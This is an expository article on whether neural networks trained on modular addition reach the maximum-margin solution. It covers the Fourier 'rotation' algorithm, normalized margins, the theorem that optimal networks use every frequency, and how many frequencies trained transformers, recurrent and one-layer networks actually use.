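# Do networks trained on modular addition reach the maximum-margin solution?

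## The task, the circular method of solving it, and the question about margins

Modular addition is ordinary addition followed by taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, the modulus. A clock uses a modulus of 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. A neural network given this task has to predict c = (a + b) mod p from a and b, where all three are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1. With p = 7, for instance, 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves remainder 2, so the right answer for (5, 4) is 2. There are only p² pairs to learn, and researchers usually choose a prime p.

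Modular addition doesn't require a neural network, but researchers train networks on it because the networks are tiny. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) compares the task to the fruit fly in biology, since a researcher can train a thousand networks and inspect every connection in each. Many different settings of the weights solve the task perfectly, so it is useful for studying why training ends at one of them. One proposed answer is that training favours the solution with the largest margin, a measure of how far the network scores the right answer above the wrong ones, relative to the size of the weights.

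The inputs carry no hint of arithmetic. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 in the number's own position and 0 everywhere else, so nothing tells the network that 5 comes after 4. The simplest network for the task has a single hidden layer. Each of its hidden units holds three lists of p weights, u, v and w. On the input (a, b) the unit looks up u(a) and v(b), adds them, squares the sum, and contributes the square times w(c) to the output score of each candidate c:

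score(c) = sum over hidden units of (u(a) + v(b))² · w(c).

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) analysed exactly this network. Other experiments replace the square with the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, or add a trainable embedding (a learned vector for each number) before the hidden layer.

The p output scores are called logits, and the network's answer is the candidate with the highest one. For training, a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, averaged over the training pairs. This loss never quite reaches zero, so training can still lower it by raising the network's confidence after every answer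 is correct. Weight decay counteracts this. In its ordinary form, it adds to the loss a small multiple of the sum of all squared weights, which is their squared L2 norm.

Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022). Their network, learning division modulo 97, fitted the half of the division table it was trained on in under a thousand steps, but needed nearly a million to do as well on the other half.

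### Addition as rotation

Pick a frequency, that is, a whole number k from 1 to (p − 1)/2, and place every number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p. With k = 1 the numbers stand in order, as on a clock face; with k = 2 each step from one number to the next covers two places instead of one. (Larger k bring nothing new, since k and p − k give the same cosine wave.) Adding a and b now amounts to adding their angles, and a full turn of the circle takes care of the remainder. To read off the answer, turn back by the angle of each candidate c and take the cosine of what is left:

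score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at a whole number of turns. Because p is prime and k is smaller than p, that happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of p, meaning that c is the right answer. Any single frequency is therefore enough for perfect accuracy. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on addition modulo 113 and found this method in its weights.

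A network has no operation for adding angles, but it can add them through multiplication. Let A, B and C be the angles of a, b and c. A hidden unit whose input weights are cosine waves receives cos A + cos B. The square of that sum contains the product 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). Multiplying by an output weight cos C then yields the wanted term cos(A + B − C), along with unwanted terms that a single unit cannot remove. A group of units can remove them if all have the same frequency and their waves start at different points of the circle (different phases), because the unwanted terms then point in different directions and cancel.

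The group need not be large. Pearce and colleagues placed the inputs on a circle in advance, trained the remaining weights at p = 67, and got perfect accuracy from five hidden units. They also proved that five or more squaring units, spaced evenly round the circle, give exactly the following score, up to a constant:

cos²(πk(a − b)/p) · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The factor in front does not depend on c, so it cannot change which candidate scores highest, but it does shrink the scores for some inputs. With p = 7 and k = 1, numbers that differ by three get a factor of only 0.05. This happens because a and b use the same input weights. If u and v can have their own phases, as in the network of Morwani and colleagues, a suitable group of units also cancels the factor and leaves the pure cosine.

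### Near misses

The trouble with a single frequency is the runner-up. These are the pure cosine scores for 5 + 4 mod 7 at each of the three available frequencies, with their sum:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2 (right)** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
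| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With any single frequency, two wrong candidates score 0.62, which is 0.38 below the right one. These are the neighbours 1 and 3 at k = 1, 5 and 6 at k = 2, and 0 and 4 at k = 3. All three waves peak together only at the right answer, so their sum is 3 there and −0.5 at every wrong candidate.

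A single frequency does much worse with a larger modulus because the numbers crowd together on the circle. The gap is 1 − cos(2π/p), which is roughly 2π²/p² when p is large and about 0.0015 at p = 113. Changing the frequency does not help, since for a prime modulus every k produces the same list of scores in a different order. Nanda and colleagues work through the case k = 14, where the candidates 8 places from the right answer on either side score 0.998. Adding the wave with k = 35, which is −0.990 at the same places, almost cancels those scores. Both waves are still close to 1 at 16 places away, and a third wave, with k = 52, brings that peak down.

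Their transformer used these three frequencies and two more, 41 and 42. When the five waves are added with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the next-highest answer, still the one 16 places away, scores about 2.6. The gap is about 2.4, compared with 0.008 for a single wave five times as tall. All 56 frequencies together give the right answer 56 and every other candidate −0.5. Per unit of wave height, the gap is about 1.01 with all 56 frequencies and 0.48 with the five, so the five provide roughly half the benefit.

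In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) give a number of frequencies that is enough for a decent gap when the frequencies are drawn at random and added with equal weight. Once the number of frequencies m passes this threshold, the gap exceeds a chosen fraction of m for every wrong candidate at once, with a chosen probability. At p = 113, four random frequencies have at least an even chance of leaving a gap above 0.4. The required number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so for even odds and the same fraction, squaring p doubles it. McCracken and colleagues add that networks can in principle learn a solution with one frequency, but such solutions have poor margins and rarely turn up in training.

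At the other extreme, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analyzed hidden units with shared input weights that are spread evenly over all frequencies and phases. The total score is then a constant plus a spike at the right answer and, when a and b differ, two ghost spikes half as high at 2a mod p and 2b mod p. The ghost spikes come from the factor cos²(πk(a − b)/p) in the sum over frequencies. The right answer still scores highest, but the ghost spikes halve the gap between it and the next-highest score.

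The sum of cosines is also a fair description of what trained networks compute. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested this directly at p = 31 on networks trained with two different learning rules. In every run, a trigonometric formula fitted only to the training pairs classified every held-out pair correctly.

### Margins, and why they need a norm

The margin of a network on a dataset is the smallest gap, over all data points, between the score of the right answer and the highest score of a wrong one, so one badly separated pair is enough to make it small. The margin determines how far the scores can move before some prediction changes. Mehendale and Chopra (2026) use this interpretation in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, where they delete parts of a network and check whether its answers stay the same.

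The margin alone, though, is weak evidence of which solution a network has found. Consider a network with one hidden unit, and suppose that u(5) = 1, v(4) = 2, w(2) = 1 and w(3) = 0.5. For the pair (5, 4), the correct candidate 2 scores (1 + 2)² · 1 = 9 and the candidate 3 scores 4.5, a gap of 4.5. If every weight is doubled, the scores become (2 + 4)² · 2 = 72 and 36. The gap grows eightfold to 36, but the network ranks all candidates as before. Doubling the weights repeatedly can therefore make any positive margin arbitrarily large.

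This growth lowers the cross-entropy loss without changing which answer scores highest. If a network's scores for 5 + 4 mod 7 are those in the k = 1 column above, softmax gives the right answer a probability of 0.31, for a loss of 1.18. Doubling the weights multiplies all the scores by 8, which raises the probability to 0.91 and lowers the loss to 0.09. Weight decay counters this growth by penalizing large weights.

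The factor of 8 is 2³, and the architecture determines the exponent. A network f with weights θ is homogeneous of degree ν if scaling all the weights by a positive factor λ scales every output by λ^ν, so that f(λθ) = λ^ν f(θ). The squaring network has ν = 3 because the square contributes two powers and the output weight contributes one. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and no bias terms has ν = 2. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) points out that only the direction of a homogeneous network's weights matters for its predictions. The length of the weights only changes the scale of the scores.

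A fair comparison between two solutions therefore requires their weight vectors to have the same length. This length is usually measured by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Dividing every weight by the norm gives a network of norm 1, and the margin of that rescaled network is the normalized margin. For a homogeneous network, it equals the original margin divided by the νth power of the norm. In the example, doubling the weights multiplied both the margin and the cube of the norm by 8, so the normalized margin did not change.

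The maximum-margin solution is the setting of the weights with the largest normalized margin. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the smallest-norm weights that classify every data point with a required margin. The two descriptions agree for homogeneous networks, but the second makes it clearer why weight decay might lead to this solution, since weight decay penalizes the norm while the cross-entropy loss falls as the margin grows. Pearce and colleagues similarly explain that networks use several frequencies because interference between the waves lowers the loss without larger weights, which weight decay would penalize.

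A norm other than L2 measures the same weights differently, so a different solution may have the largest normalized margin. The gaps computed above are not yet normalized margins because they are per unit of wave height. Converting them requires knowing how large the weights must be to produce a wave of a given height, which depends on the norm and on how the wave is divided among the hidden units.

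### The puzzle

For the squaring network, trained on all p² pairs, Morwani and colleagues proved that every maximum-margin solution uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. At p = 113, that would be 56 frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the first network for this task to be fully reverse-engineered, used five.

The difference could have several causes. The theorem uses a different weight norm from the L2 norm that ordinary weight decay penalizes. Theorems on implicit bias (a training method's tendency to reach some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others) connect training to margins, but they may guarantee less than the true maximum. Random starting weights and the number of hidden units may determine which frequencies survive before margins have any effect. Training may also stop too early, or use too much weight decay, to reach the limit that the theorem describes. The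 transformer also differs from the theorem's network in having an embedding and an attention layer before its hidden units.

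## Why the maximum-margin solution uses every frequency

The theorem of Morwani and colleagues concerns the squaring network described above, in which each hidden unit, or neuron, holds three lists of weights u, v and w. The modulus p is a prime greater than 2, the data are all p² pairs, and the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons. The theorem measures the weights by the L2,3 norm: take the ordinary L2 norm of each neuron's 3p weights, cube it, add up the cubes over all neurons, and take the cube root of the total. Under these assumptions the largest possible normalized margin is

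γ* = √(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)).

This margin is about 0.017 at p = 7 and 0.00023 at p = 113. The values are small only because all the weights together are limited to a total norm of 1.

Every network that reaches γ* has two properties:

- Each neuron has a single frequency k. Its weights are u(a) = λ cos(2πka/p + θ_u), v(b) = λ cos(2πkb/p + θ_v) and w(c) = λ cos(2πkc/p + θ_w), with the same height λ in all three lists and with phases that satisfy θ_u + θ_v = θ_w.
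- Each frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 occurs in at least one neuron.

Each neuron uses a single frequency because that gives the most margin for a given norm, which would be true even if the whole network used only one frequency. The solution uses every frequency because every wrong answer must be equally far from the right one.

### From the smallest gap to an average

The margin is hard to maximize directly. Changing one neuron can affect which input pair has the smallest margin and which wrong answer scores highest, so the margin is not a sum of contributions from separate neurons.

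Morwani and colleagues get around this by comparing the margin with an average that is such a sum. For any weights of norm 1,

smallest gap ≤ average gap to the highest wrong answer ≤ average gap to all wrong answers ≤ γ*.

Both averages weight all p² pairs equally. The first inequality holds because the smallest of a set of numbers cannot exceed their average. The second holds because the highest wrong score is at least as large as the average wrong score. The last takes some calculation, but this can be done one neuron at a time, because the average gap to all wrong answers contains no minimum or maximum and so is a sum of the neurons' contributions.

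The remaining step is to find one network for which all four quantities are equal. Its smallest gap is γ*, the largest that any network can achieve. The network and the equal weighting of the pairs form a certificate pair, which means that the network has the largest average margin under that weighting, and no other weighting of the pairs gives this network a smaller average. Equal weights are a natural guess because the addition table is symmetrical. Adding the same number to a and to c in every entry gives back the same table.

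The chain of inequalities also applies to every other maximum-margin network. If a network's smallest gap is γ*, every inequality in the chain must be an equality. The network must therefore have the same gap on every pair, its wrong answers must all tie, and each neuron must contribute as much to the average as its norm allows.

### Why a neuron prefers one frequency

The contribution of one neuron to the score of candidate c expands to

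(u(a) + v(b))² · w(c) = u(a)² w(c) + v(b)² w(c) + 2u(a)v(b)w(c).

We can assume that the weights w(c) sum to zero, because adding a constant to w raises the scores of all candidates equally. For a fixed a, as b runs through all p numbers, the right answer a + b runs through all p candidates, so the average of u(a)² w(a + b) is zero. The v(b)² term averages to zero in the same way, leaving only 2u(a)v(b)w(a + b). This step needs the whole addition table, because the squared terms need not average to zero if some pairs are missing. For every pair, the scores of the p candidates sum to zero, so the average wrong score is −1/(p − 1) times the right one. The neuron's average gap is therefore p/(p − 1) times the average of 2u(a)v(b)w(a + b).

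Any list of p numbers is a sum of a constant and waves with the frequencies 1 to (p − 1)/2. The discrete Fourier transform of u expresses this as a list of complex numbers û(j), whose size and angle give the height and phase of the wave with frequency j. Here j runs up to p − 1, and j and p − j belong to the same wave. The product of two waves with different frequencies averages to zero over all a, so a wave in u contributes only if v and w contain the same frequency. Morwani and colleagues arrive at

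average gap = 2/((p − 1)p²) · Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j), summed over all j except 0.

If U, V and W are the heights of the waves with frequency k in the three lists, the same quantity is

average gap = p/(2(p − 1)) · Σ UVW cos(θ_u + θ_v − θ_w), summed over k from 1 to (p − 1)/2,

where the heights and phases may differ from one frequency to the next.

Phases do not affect the norm, so the best choice makes every cosine equal to 1, which means θ_u + θ_v = θ_w. Heights do affect it, because the neuron's squared norm is p/2 times the sum of U² + V² + W² over all frequencies, plus a term from the constant parts, which contribute nothing to the gap. For a given squared norm at one frequency, the product UVW is largest when the three heights are equal.

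The remaining choice is how to divide the squared norm among frequencies. A frequency's contribution is cubic in the heights, while the squared norm it uses is quadratic, which favours concentration. Suppose we take a neuron with one frequency and move half of its squared norm to another. Each height at the original frequency shrinks by a factor of √2, and the product of the three by a factor of about 2.83. The two frequencies together then contribute 71% of what the neuron contributed before. With an even split over all 35 frequencies at p = 71, the total is 17%. A neuron with one frequency and norm 1 has waves of height √(2/(3p)), and putting this height into the formula gives exactly γ*.

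Nothing in this calculation favours one frequency over another, or many frequencies over a few. Even a network whose neurons all have frequency 1 can have an average gap of γ*.

### Putting the neurons together

The network is homogeneous of degree 3, so a neuron of norm r contributes r³ times as much as the same neuron scaled to norm 1. Bounding the L2,3 norm bounds the sum of these cubes. Any mixture of optimal neurons with L2,3 norm 1 therefore has an average gap of γ*, whatever the neurons' sizes and frequencies. Morwani and colleagues chose this norm because it allows this freedom in building a network.

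They use that freedom to make every single gap equal to the average. Let A, B and C again be the angles of a, b and c at some frequency. The wanted wave expands into four products:

cos(A + B − C) = cos A cos B cos C − sin A sin B cos C + sin A cos B sin C + cos A sin B sin C.

Two neurons produce one product. For cos A cos B cos C, one neuron has cosine waves in all three lists, and the other has the same waves with the signs of v and w reversed. Their sum is

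(cos A + cos B)² cos C − (cos A − cos B)² cos C = 4 cos A cos B cos C,

and the squares cancel exactly. Sine waves are cosine waves with a shifted phase, so the other three products work in the same way. That makes eight neurons for each frequency. With (p − 1)/2 frequencies the total is 4(p − 1), which explains the width in the theorem: 24 neurons at p = 7 and 448 at p = 113. The output is the sum of all the pure cosine waves, which has one value at the right answer and a single lower value at every wrong one. All four quantities in the chain are then equal.

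The construction is a special case of one in Gromov's earlier paper, *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023). Gromov's neurons are cosine waves with θ_u and θ_v drawn at random and θ_w set to their sum. This removes the phases from the wanted wave, so its copies in different neurons add up, while the unwanted waves keep random phases and largely cancel. The cancellation is approximate and improves with width, because extra neurons repeat the same frequencies with other phases. They add no new features.

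Both constructions need separate weights for the two inputs. One of the unwanted terms has the phase θ_u − θ_v. If a and b share their weights, this phase is zero in every neuron, so no choice of phases can cancel the term. This term causes the ghost spikes that He and colleagues derived. If their evenly spread network is treated as the theorem's network with u = v, its normalized margin is exactly γ*/2.

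### Why the network needs all the frequencies

The average gap does not depend on the mix of frequencies, but the smallest gap does. Let a_k be the share of frequency k in the network's budget, that is, the sum of the cubed norms of its neurons with frequency k, divided by the total for all neurons. The shares add up to 1. Consider a wrong candidate that lies δ places from the right answer. Averaged over all pairs, the gap between the two is

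√(2/27) / p^(3/2) · G(δ), where G(δ) = Σ a_k (1 − cos(2πkδ/p)).

The margin cannot exceed this value for any nonzero δ, so it is at most the smallest of these values. Groups of neurons that cancel their unwanted terms, like the groups of eight, reach this limit. The best margin for a given set of shares is therefore proportional to the smallest value of G(δ) over all nonzero δ.

For p = 7 there are three frequencies and three distances, because a candidate that is δ places above the right answer has the same gap as one that is δ places below it.

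| Shares of frequencies 1, 2 and 3 | G at 1 place | G at 2 places | G at 3 places | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.377 | 1.223 | 1.901 | 0.377 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.800 | 1.562 | 1.139 | 0.800 |
| 0.357, 0.643, 0 | 0.921 | 1.659 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.167 | 1.167 | 1.167 | 1.167 |

The three gaps in each row average 1.167. Frequency 1 alone makes the gap much larger than necessary for distant candidates and leaves it small for neighbours. Adding frequency 2 shifts some of the excess to the neighbours. The third row uses the best possible weighting of these two frequencies, but its smallest gap is still about a fifth below the average, because the gap for candidates two places away stays above average under any weighting of the two.

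The same holds for every prime p. For any frequency, the cosines at the p − 1 nonzero distances sum to −1, so the average of G over these distances is 1 + 1/(p − 1) = p/(p − 1), whatever the shares are. The smallest value equals this average only if G is the same at every distance. Because waves with different frequencies are linearly independent, this happens exactly when all the shares equal 2/(p − 1). Multiplying p/(p − 1) by the constant in front of G gives γ* again.

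Morwani and colleagues reach this conclusion differently. In a maximum-margin network, all pairs have the same gap and all wrong answers tie, so the score must be a function of a and b alone, plus a spike of height γ* at the right answer. The spike contains every frequency equally. The function of a and b cannot supply any of these waves, because they vary with c. A neuron with frequency k can supply only the wave with frequency k, so each frequency needs its own neuron. The theorem guarantees at least one neuron for each frequency. The calculation with shares also shows that the cubed norms must add up to the same total at every frequency.

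At p = 71, a single frequency gives only 0.4% of γ*. The earlier comparison for p = 113 also holds for normalized margins, because G(δ) is the gap per unit of wave height. If the theorem's network used only the five frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' transformer, in equal shares, its normalized margin would be about half of γ*.

Some evidence suggests that trained networks follow the same trend. McCracken and colleagues grouped networks with one hidden layer and a trainable embedding by how many frequencies they had learned, and found larger margins in the groups with more frequencies. However, they averaged the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score over the whole dataset, while the theorem concerns the smallest such gap at a fixed norm. The trend may partly reflect larger weights or a different architecture.

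Morwani and colleagues also extend the analysis from modular addition to finite groups, where the conclusion that the network uses every frequency holds less generally than the conclusion that each neuron specializes in one. Finite groups are finite sets with a rule for combining two elements, such as performing one rearrangement of five objects after another. Irreducible representations, which describe the elements by matrices, take the place of frequencies. In the groups they consider, each neuron of a maximum-margin network still specializes in one representation. For some groups, however, the network leaves certain representations out, and then only some classes of wrong answers share the highest score among wrong answers. The others score further below the correct answer than the margin requires. Modular addition avoids this because equal shares of all frequencies put every wrong answer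 the same distance below the correct one.

### A network that memorizes the table

The squaring network can also solve modular addition with weights that aren't waves, so the theorem about the best solution is not trivial. Morwani and colleagues show this with a network that stores the addition table. It has two neurons for every pair (a, b), 2p² in all. In one, u is 1 at position a, v is 1 at position b, and w is 1/4 at the right answer, with zeros everywhere else. The other has the same entries with the signs of v and w reversed. On the input (a, b), the two add up to (1 + 1)²/4 − (1 − 1)²/4 = 1 at the right answer. If only one of the inputs matches, they contribute 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, and if neither matches, both contribute 0.

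This network classifies all p² pairs correctly, and its wrong answers all tie at zero. In that respect it is as good as the optimal network. It also contains every frequency, since a list with a single nonzero entry has waves of equal height at all frequencies. But its margin is smaller because each neuron divides its norm among all the frequencies. Even with u, v and w rescaled to the same size, which maximizes the normalized margin, that margin is only √2 · (p − 1)/p^(3/2) times γ*, or 17% of γ* at p = 71.

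The lookup table's margin is still about forty times that of a network with one frequency. This is a little surprising, since the single-frequency network performs something recognizable as addition. But a large margin on the complete table requires well-separated answers, and a lookup table separates its answers well. Its disadvantage is the norm it needs to do so.

### Adding more than two numbers

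Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of k numbers modulo p. Each neuron now has k lists of input weights and raises their sum to the kth power instead of squaring it:

(u₁(a₁) + … + u_k(a_k))^k · w(c).

The network is homogeneous of degree k + 1, and the norm changes accordingly to L2,k+1, which adds up the (k + 1)th powers of the neurons' L2 norms. With all p^k inputs as data and at least 2^(2k−2) · (p − 1) neurons, the largest normalized margin is

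γ* = 2 · k! / ((2k + 2)^((k+1)/2) · (p − 1) · p^((k−1)/2)).

For k = 2 this reduces to the value found by Morwani and colleagues. The maximum-margin networks have the same structure as before. Each neuron has one frequency, the phases of its k input waves add up to the phase of its output wave, and every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 occurs.

The proof for k numbers is similar. Expanding the power leaves one useful term, the product of all k input weights with the output weight. Concentrating on a single frequency helps even more than it does for k = 2 because the product has more factors. The number of neurons grows quickly with k. The cosine of the sum of k angles minus C expands into 2^k products, and each product takes 2^(k−1) neurons, so one frequency needs 8 neurons for two numbers, 32 for three and 128 for four.

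Li and colleagues note that their bound on the width may not be the tightest possible, and a tighter one does exist for adding two numbers. Six neurons per frequency are enough if the neurons, numbered n = 0 to 5, have the phases θ_u = 60°·n, θ_v = 240°·n and θ_w = 300°·n. All the unwanted terms then cancel, so the theorem of Morwani and colleagues holds with as few as 3(p − 1) neurons.

### Tests on trained networks

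Morwani and colleagues tested their prediction at p = 71 on a network with 500 neurons; the construction in the proof needs only 280. They trained it by gradient descent on all 5,041 pairs for 40,000 steps, raising the learning rate during training, and added a small penalty on the L2,3 norm to the cross-entropy loss. The normalized margin rose and levelled off towards the predicted γ*, which is about 0.00046 at this modulus. Edelman and colleagues show the same behaviour at p = 23. By the end of training at p = 71, each neuron's input weights had almost all their power at a single frequency, and together the neurons covered every frequency.

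The agreement in the margin is the strongest part of this evidence. The derivation fixes γ* with no free parameters, and a network with missing or badly balanced frequencies could not come close to it. Gradient descent can therefore find the global optimum here, which the theorem does not guarantee. But the experiment satisfies every assumption of the theorem, including the unusual norm. In a companion network with ReLU units and an ordinary L2 penalty, a typical neuron ended with roughly 90% of its power at one frequency. The theorem gives no maximum margin for that network, so there was no predicted value to compare its margin with.

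The features alone are weaker evidence of margin maximization. Li and colleagues trained a network to add four numbers modulo 47, with 2,944 neurons, the number in their theorem. They trained on only half of the 47⁴ possible inputs, whereas the theorem assumes all of them. The neurons still converged to single frequencies, with nearly equal numbers of neurons at each of the 23 frequencies. This fits the prediction well, but other mechanisms can produce the same pattern.

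Gromov trained squaring networks by plain gradient descent with no weight penalty, using squared error instead of cross-entropy. In the trained networks, the difference θ_u + θ_v − θ_w clustered sharply around zero, as in his construction. Squared error is smallest when the score is 1 at the right answer and 0 at all others, so it does not reward a growing margin. But that target is a spike, and by the Fourier argument above, a network of single-frequency neurons can match it only by using every frequency.

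Random starting weights could also explain why trained networks use every frequency. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed the squaring network with separate input weights, trained on the complete table with cross-entropy. They fixed the lengths of the weight vectors, let the directions change, and studied the early period when the scores are still small. With probability one, each neuron ends at a single frequency with θ_u + θ_v = θ_w. If the starting directions are uniformly random, each neuron is equally likely to end at any frequency, so a wide network covers all of them almost evenly. The resulting neurons have the form that the maximum-margin theorem prescribes, but their frequencies depend on the random starting directions and not on a comparison of margins between different sets of frequencies.

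## How many frequencies trained networks use

Some trained networks use every frequency, as the maximum-margin theorem predicts. These networks have one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, like the network in the theorem. Transformers, recurrent networks and networks with a trainable embedding use far fewer. Most of these results come from separate papers that count frequencies differently, and the method can change the count by several.

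### What it means to use a frequency

A frequency can count as used if the weights contain a lot of it, if a group of neurons specializes in it, or if the network does worse without it. Nanda and colleagues applied all three tests to their transformer, which has a trainable embedding that maps each number to 128 values, an attention layer that combines the values for the two numbers, and then 512 ReLU units.

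The Fourier transform of a weight matrix shows how much power the weights have at each frequency. In the embedding, six of the 56 frequencies had a size clearly above zero. Only five of these, the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, played a significant part in the later layers. The matrix that turns the activity of the hidden units into output scores has a rank of about 10, so its columns are approximately combinations of ten independent patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The part of the matrix not captured by these patterns has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm.

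Nanda and colleagues grouped the hidden neurons by fitting each one's activity with a quadratic polynomial in the sine and cosine waves of a single frequency. The fit explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons. These form five clusters, one for each key frequency; the cluster at frequency 14, for example, has 44 neurons. The other 79 miss the 85% cut-off, so the cluster sizes depend on the choice of cut-off.

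Ablation means deleting a component and measuring the effect on performance. Deleting any one key frequency from the output scores increased the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did not increase it. Deleting everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. All the methods therefore give a count of five for this transformer, apart from the sixth frequency in the embedding.

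The rank of a weight matrix, meaning its number of independent components, is not always twice the number of frequencies the network uses. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each symbol. The network learned addition modulo 113, with a hidden state of 256 numbers and a trainable embedding. Six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54) dominated the embedding, the hidden states and the output weights. For full accuracy, the output weights needed 12 independent components, two per frequency, but the weights that carry the hidden state from one step to the next needed 32.

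Rangamani then deleted frequencies from the output weights. With any single frequency missing, accuracy stayed at 99.4% or higher, and with frequencies 47 and 29 missing it was still 100%. Deleting 54 as well lowered it to 87.3%. After two more deletions it was 6.2%, and with all six deleted it fell to the level of chance. Measured by power, this network uses six frequencies, but four are enough for perfect accuracy. Someone who deleted only one frequency at a time might conclude that none mattered much.

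For a question about margins, the loss is more informative than accuracy, which measures only whether the right answer still scores highest. A frequency that widens the gap between the right answer and the runner-up affects the loss even if accuracy stays the same. He et al. computed the loss of hand-built squaring networks with different numbers of frequencies. Each network has 128 neurons with weights on the same scale, and the modulus is 23, so 11 frequencies are available.

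| Frequencies in the network | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.64 | 0.60 | 0.029 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

With evenly spaced phases, the right answer scores highest in all these networks, so accuracy would be 100% in each, even though the loss falls by 14 orders of magnitude across them.

Some networks also lack a clear boundary between the frequencies they use and the rest. *Grokking Can Be Steered* trained networks with one-hot inputs and two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, which have 15 frequencies available at p = 31. It ranked the frequencies by their power in the first layer, kept only the strongest, and counted how many each network needed to recover 95% of its full test accuracy. Networks trained with the standard optimizer Adam needed 6.7 frequencies on average.

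That number depends heavily on the 95% criterion. In a related set of runs, the four strongest frequencies gave 57% accuracy, six gave 86%, eight gave 97% and ten gave 100%. Deleting two frequencies at random reduced accuracy to 94%, so the weaker frequencies also contributed to accuracy. The neurons were less specialized too. On average, a neuron's strongest frequency held only 67% of its input power.

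The learning rule, which turns errors into weight changes, also affected how many frequencies the networks needed. Deep feedback control replaces the gradient of the loss with a signal from a controller that steers the network's output towards a target. Networks trained with it needed 9.3 frequencies by the same test. Networks trained with the ordinary gradient, rescaled to the same size for every first-layer neuron, needed about ten.

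The extra frequencies under deep feedback control did not come with a larger margin relative to the size of the weights. At the same weight decay, networks trained with Adam had an average gap of 5.02 between the right answer and the runner-up, with a weight norm of 26.1. With deep feedback control, the gap was 0.54 and the norm 13.1. A network with two hidden ReLU layers has homogeneity degree 3, so each gap should be divided by the cube of the norm, which gives 0.00028 for Adam and 0.00024 for deep feedback control. The comparison is rough because these networks have bias terms, which break exact homogeneity, and the gaps are averages over the training pairs, while the margin is the minimum.

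Counting clusters of neurons is also difficult. In about a quarter of the networks that McCracken and colleagues trained in one large batch of runs, some neurons combined several multiples of one frequency, such as 7, 14, 21, up to 42. In one network, deleting a cluster of four such neurons had little effect on accuracy. Whether to count such a cluster is a matter of convention.

### Counts by architecture

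With these differences in mind, here are the main measurements. Width is the number of hidden units per layer or, for the recurrent network, the size of the hidden state.

| Network | Modulus (frequencies available) | Width | Optimizer | Weight decay | Share of pairs used for training | Frequencies used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues: one hidden ReLU layer, one-hot inputs | 71 (35) | 500 | Gradient descent | 0.0001 | 100% | Neurons spread almost evenly over the 35 |
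| He and colleagues: one hidden ReLU layer, one-hot inputs | 23 (11) | 512 | AdamW | – | 100% | All 11 |
| McCracken and colleagues: one hidden layer, one-hot inputs | 59–66 (29–33) | 1,024 | Adam | 0.00001 | 90% | About half the modulus |
| McCracken and colleagues: two to four hidden layers, one-hot inputs | 59–66 (29–33) | 1,024 | Adam | 0.00001 | 90% | Far fewer, of order log n |
| McCracken and colleagues: one hidden layer, trainable embedding | 59–66 (29–33) | 1,024 | Adam | 0.00001 | 90% | Far fewer, of order log n |
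| *Grokking Can Be Steered*: two hidden layers, one-hot inputs | 31 (15) | 256 | Adam | 0.001 | 60% | 6.7 for 95% of accuracy (9.3 with deep feedback control) |
| Nanda and colleagues: transformer, trainable embedding | 113 (56) | 512 | AdamW | 1 | 30% | 5 (6 in the embedding) |
| Rangamani: recurrent network, trainable embedding | 113 (56) | 256 | Adam | 0.00005 | 30–70% | 6 to 8 |

The weight decay values can't be compared directly because the training setups apply decay differently. At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay. Nanda and colleagues used a decay of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, so each step removed 0.1% of every weight. The runs with ordinary Adam added the decay term to the gradient, which Adam then rescaled. Morwani and colleagues added an L2 penalty to the loss and used plain gradient descent.

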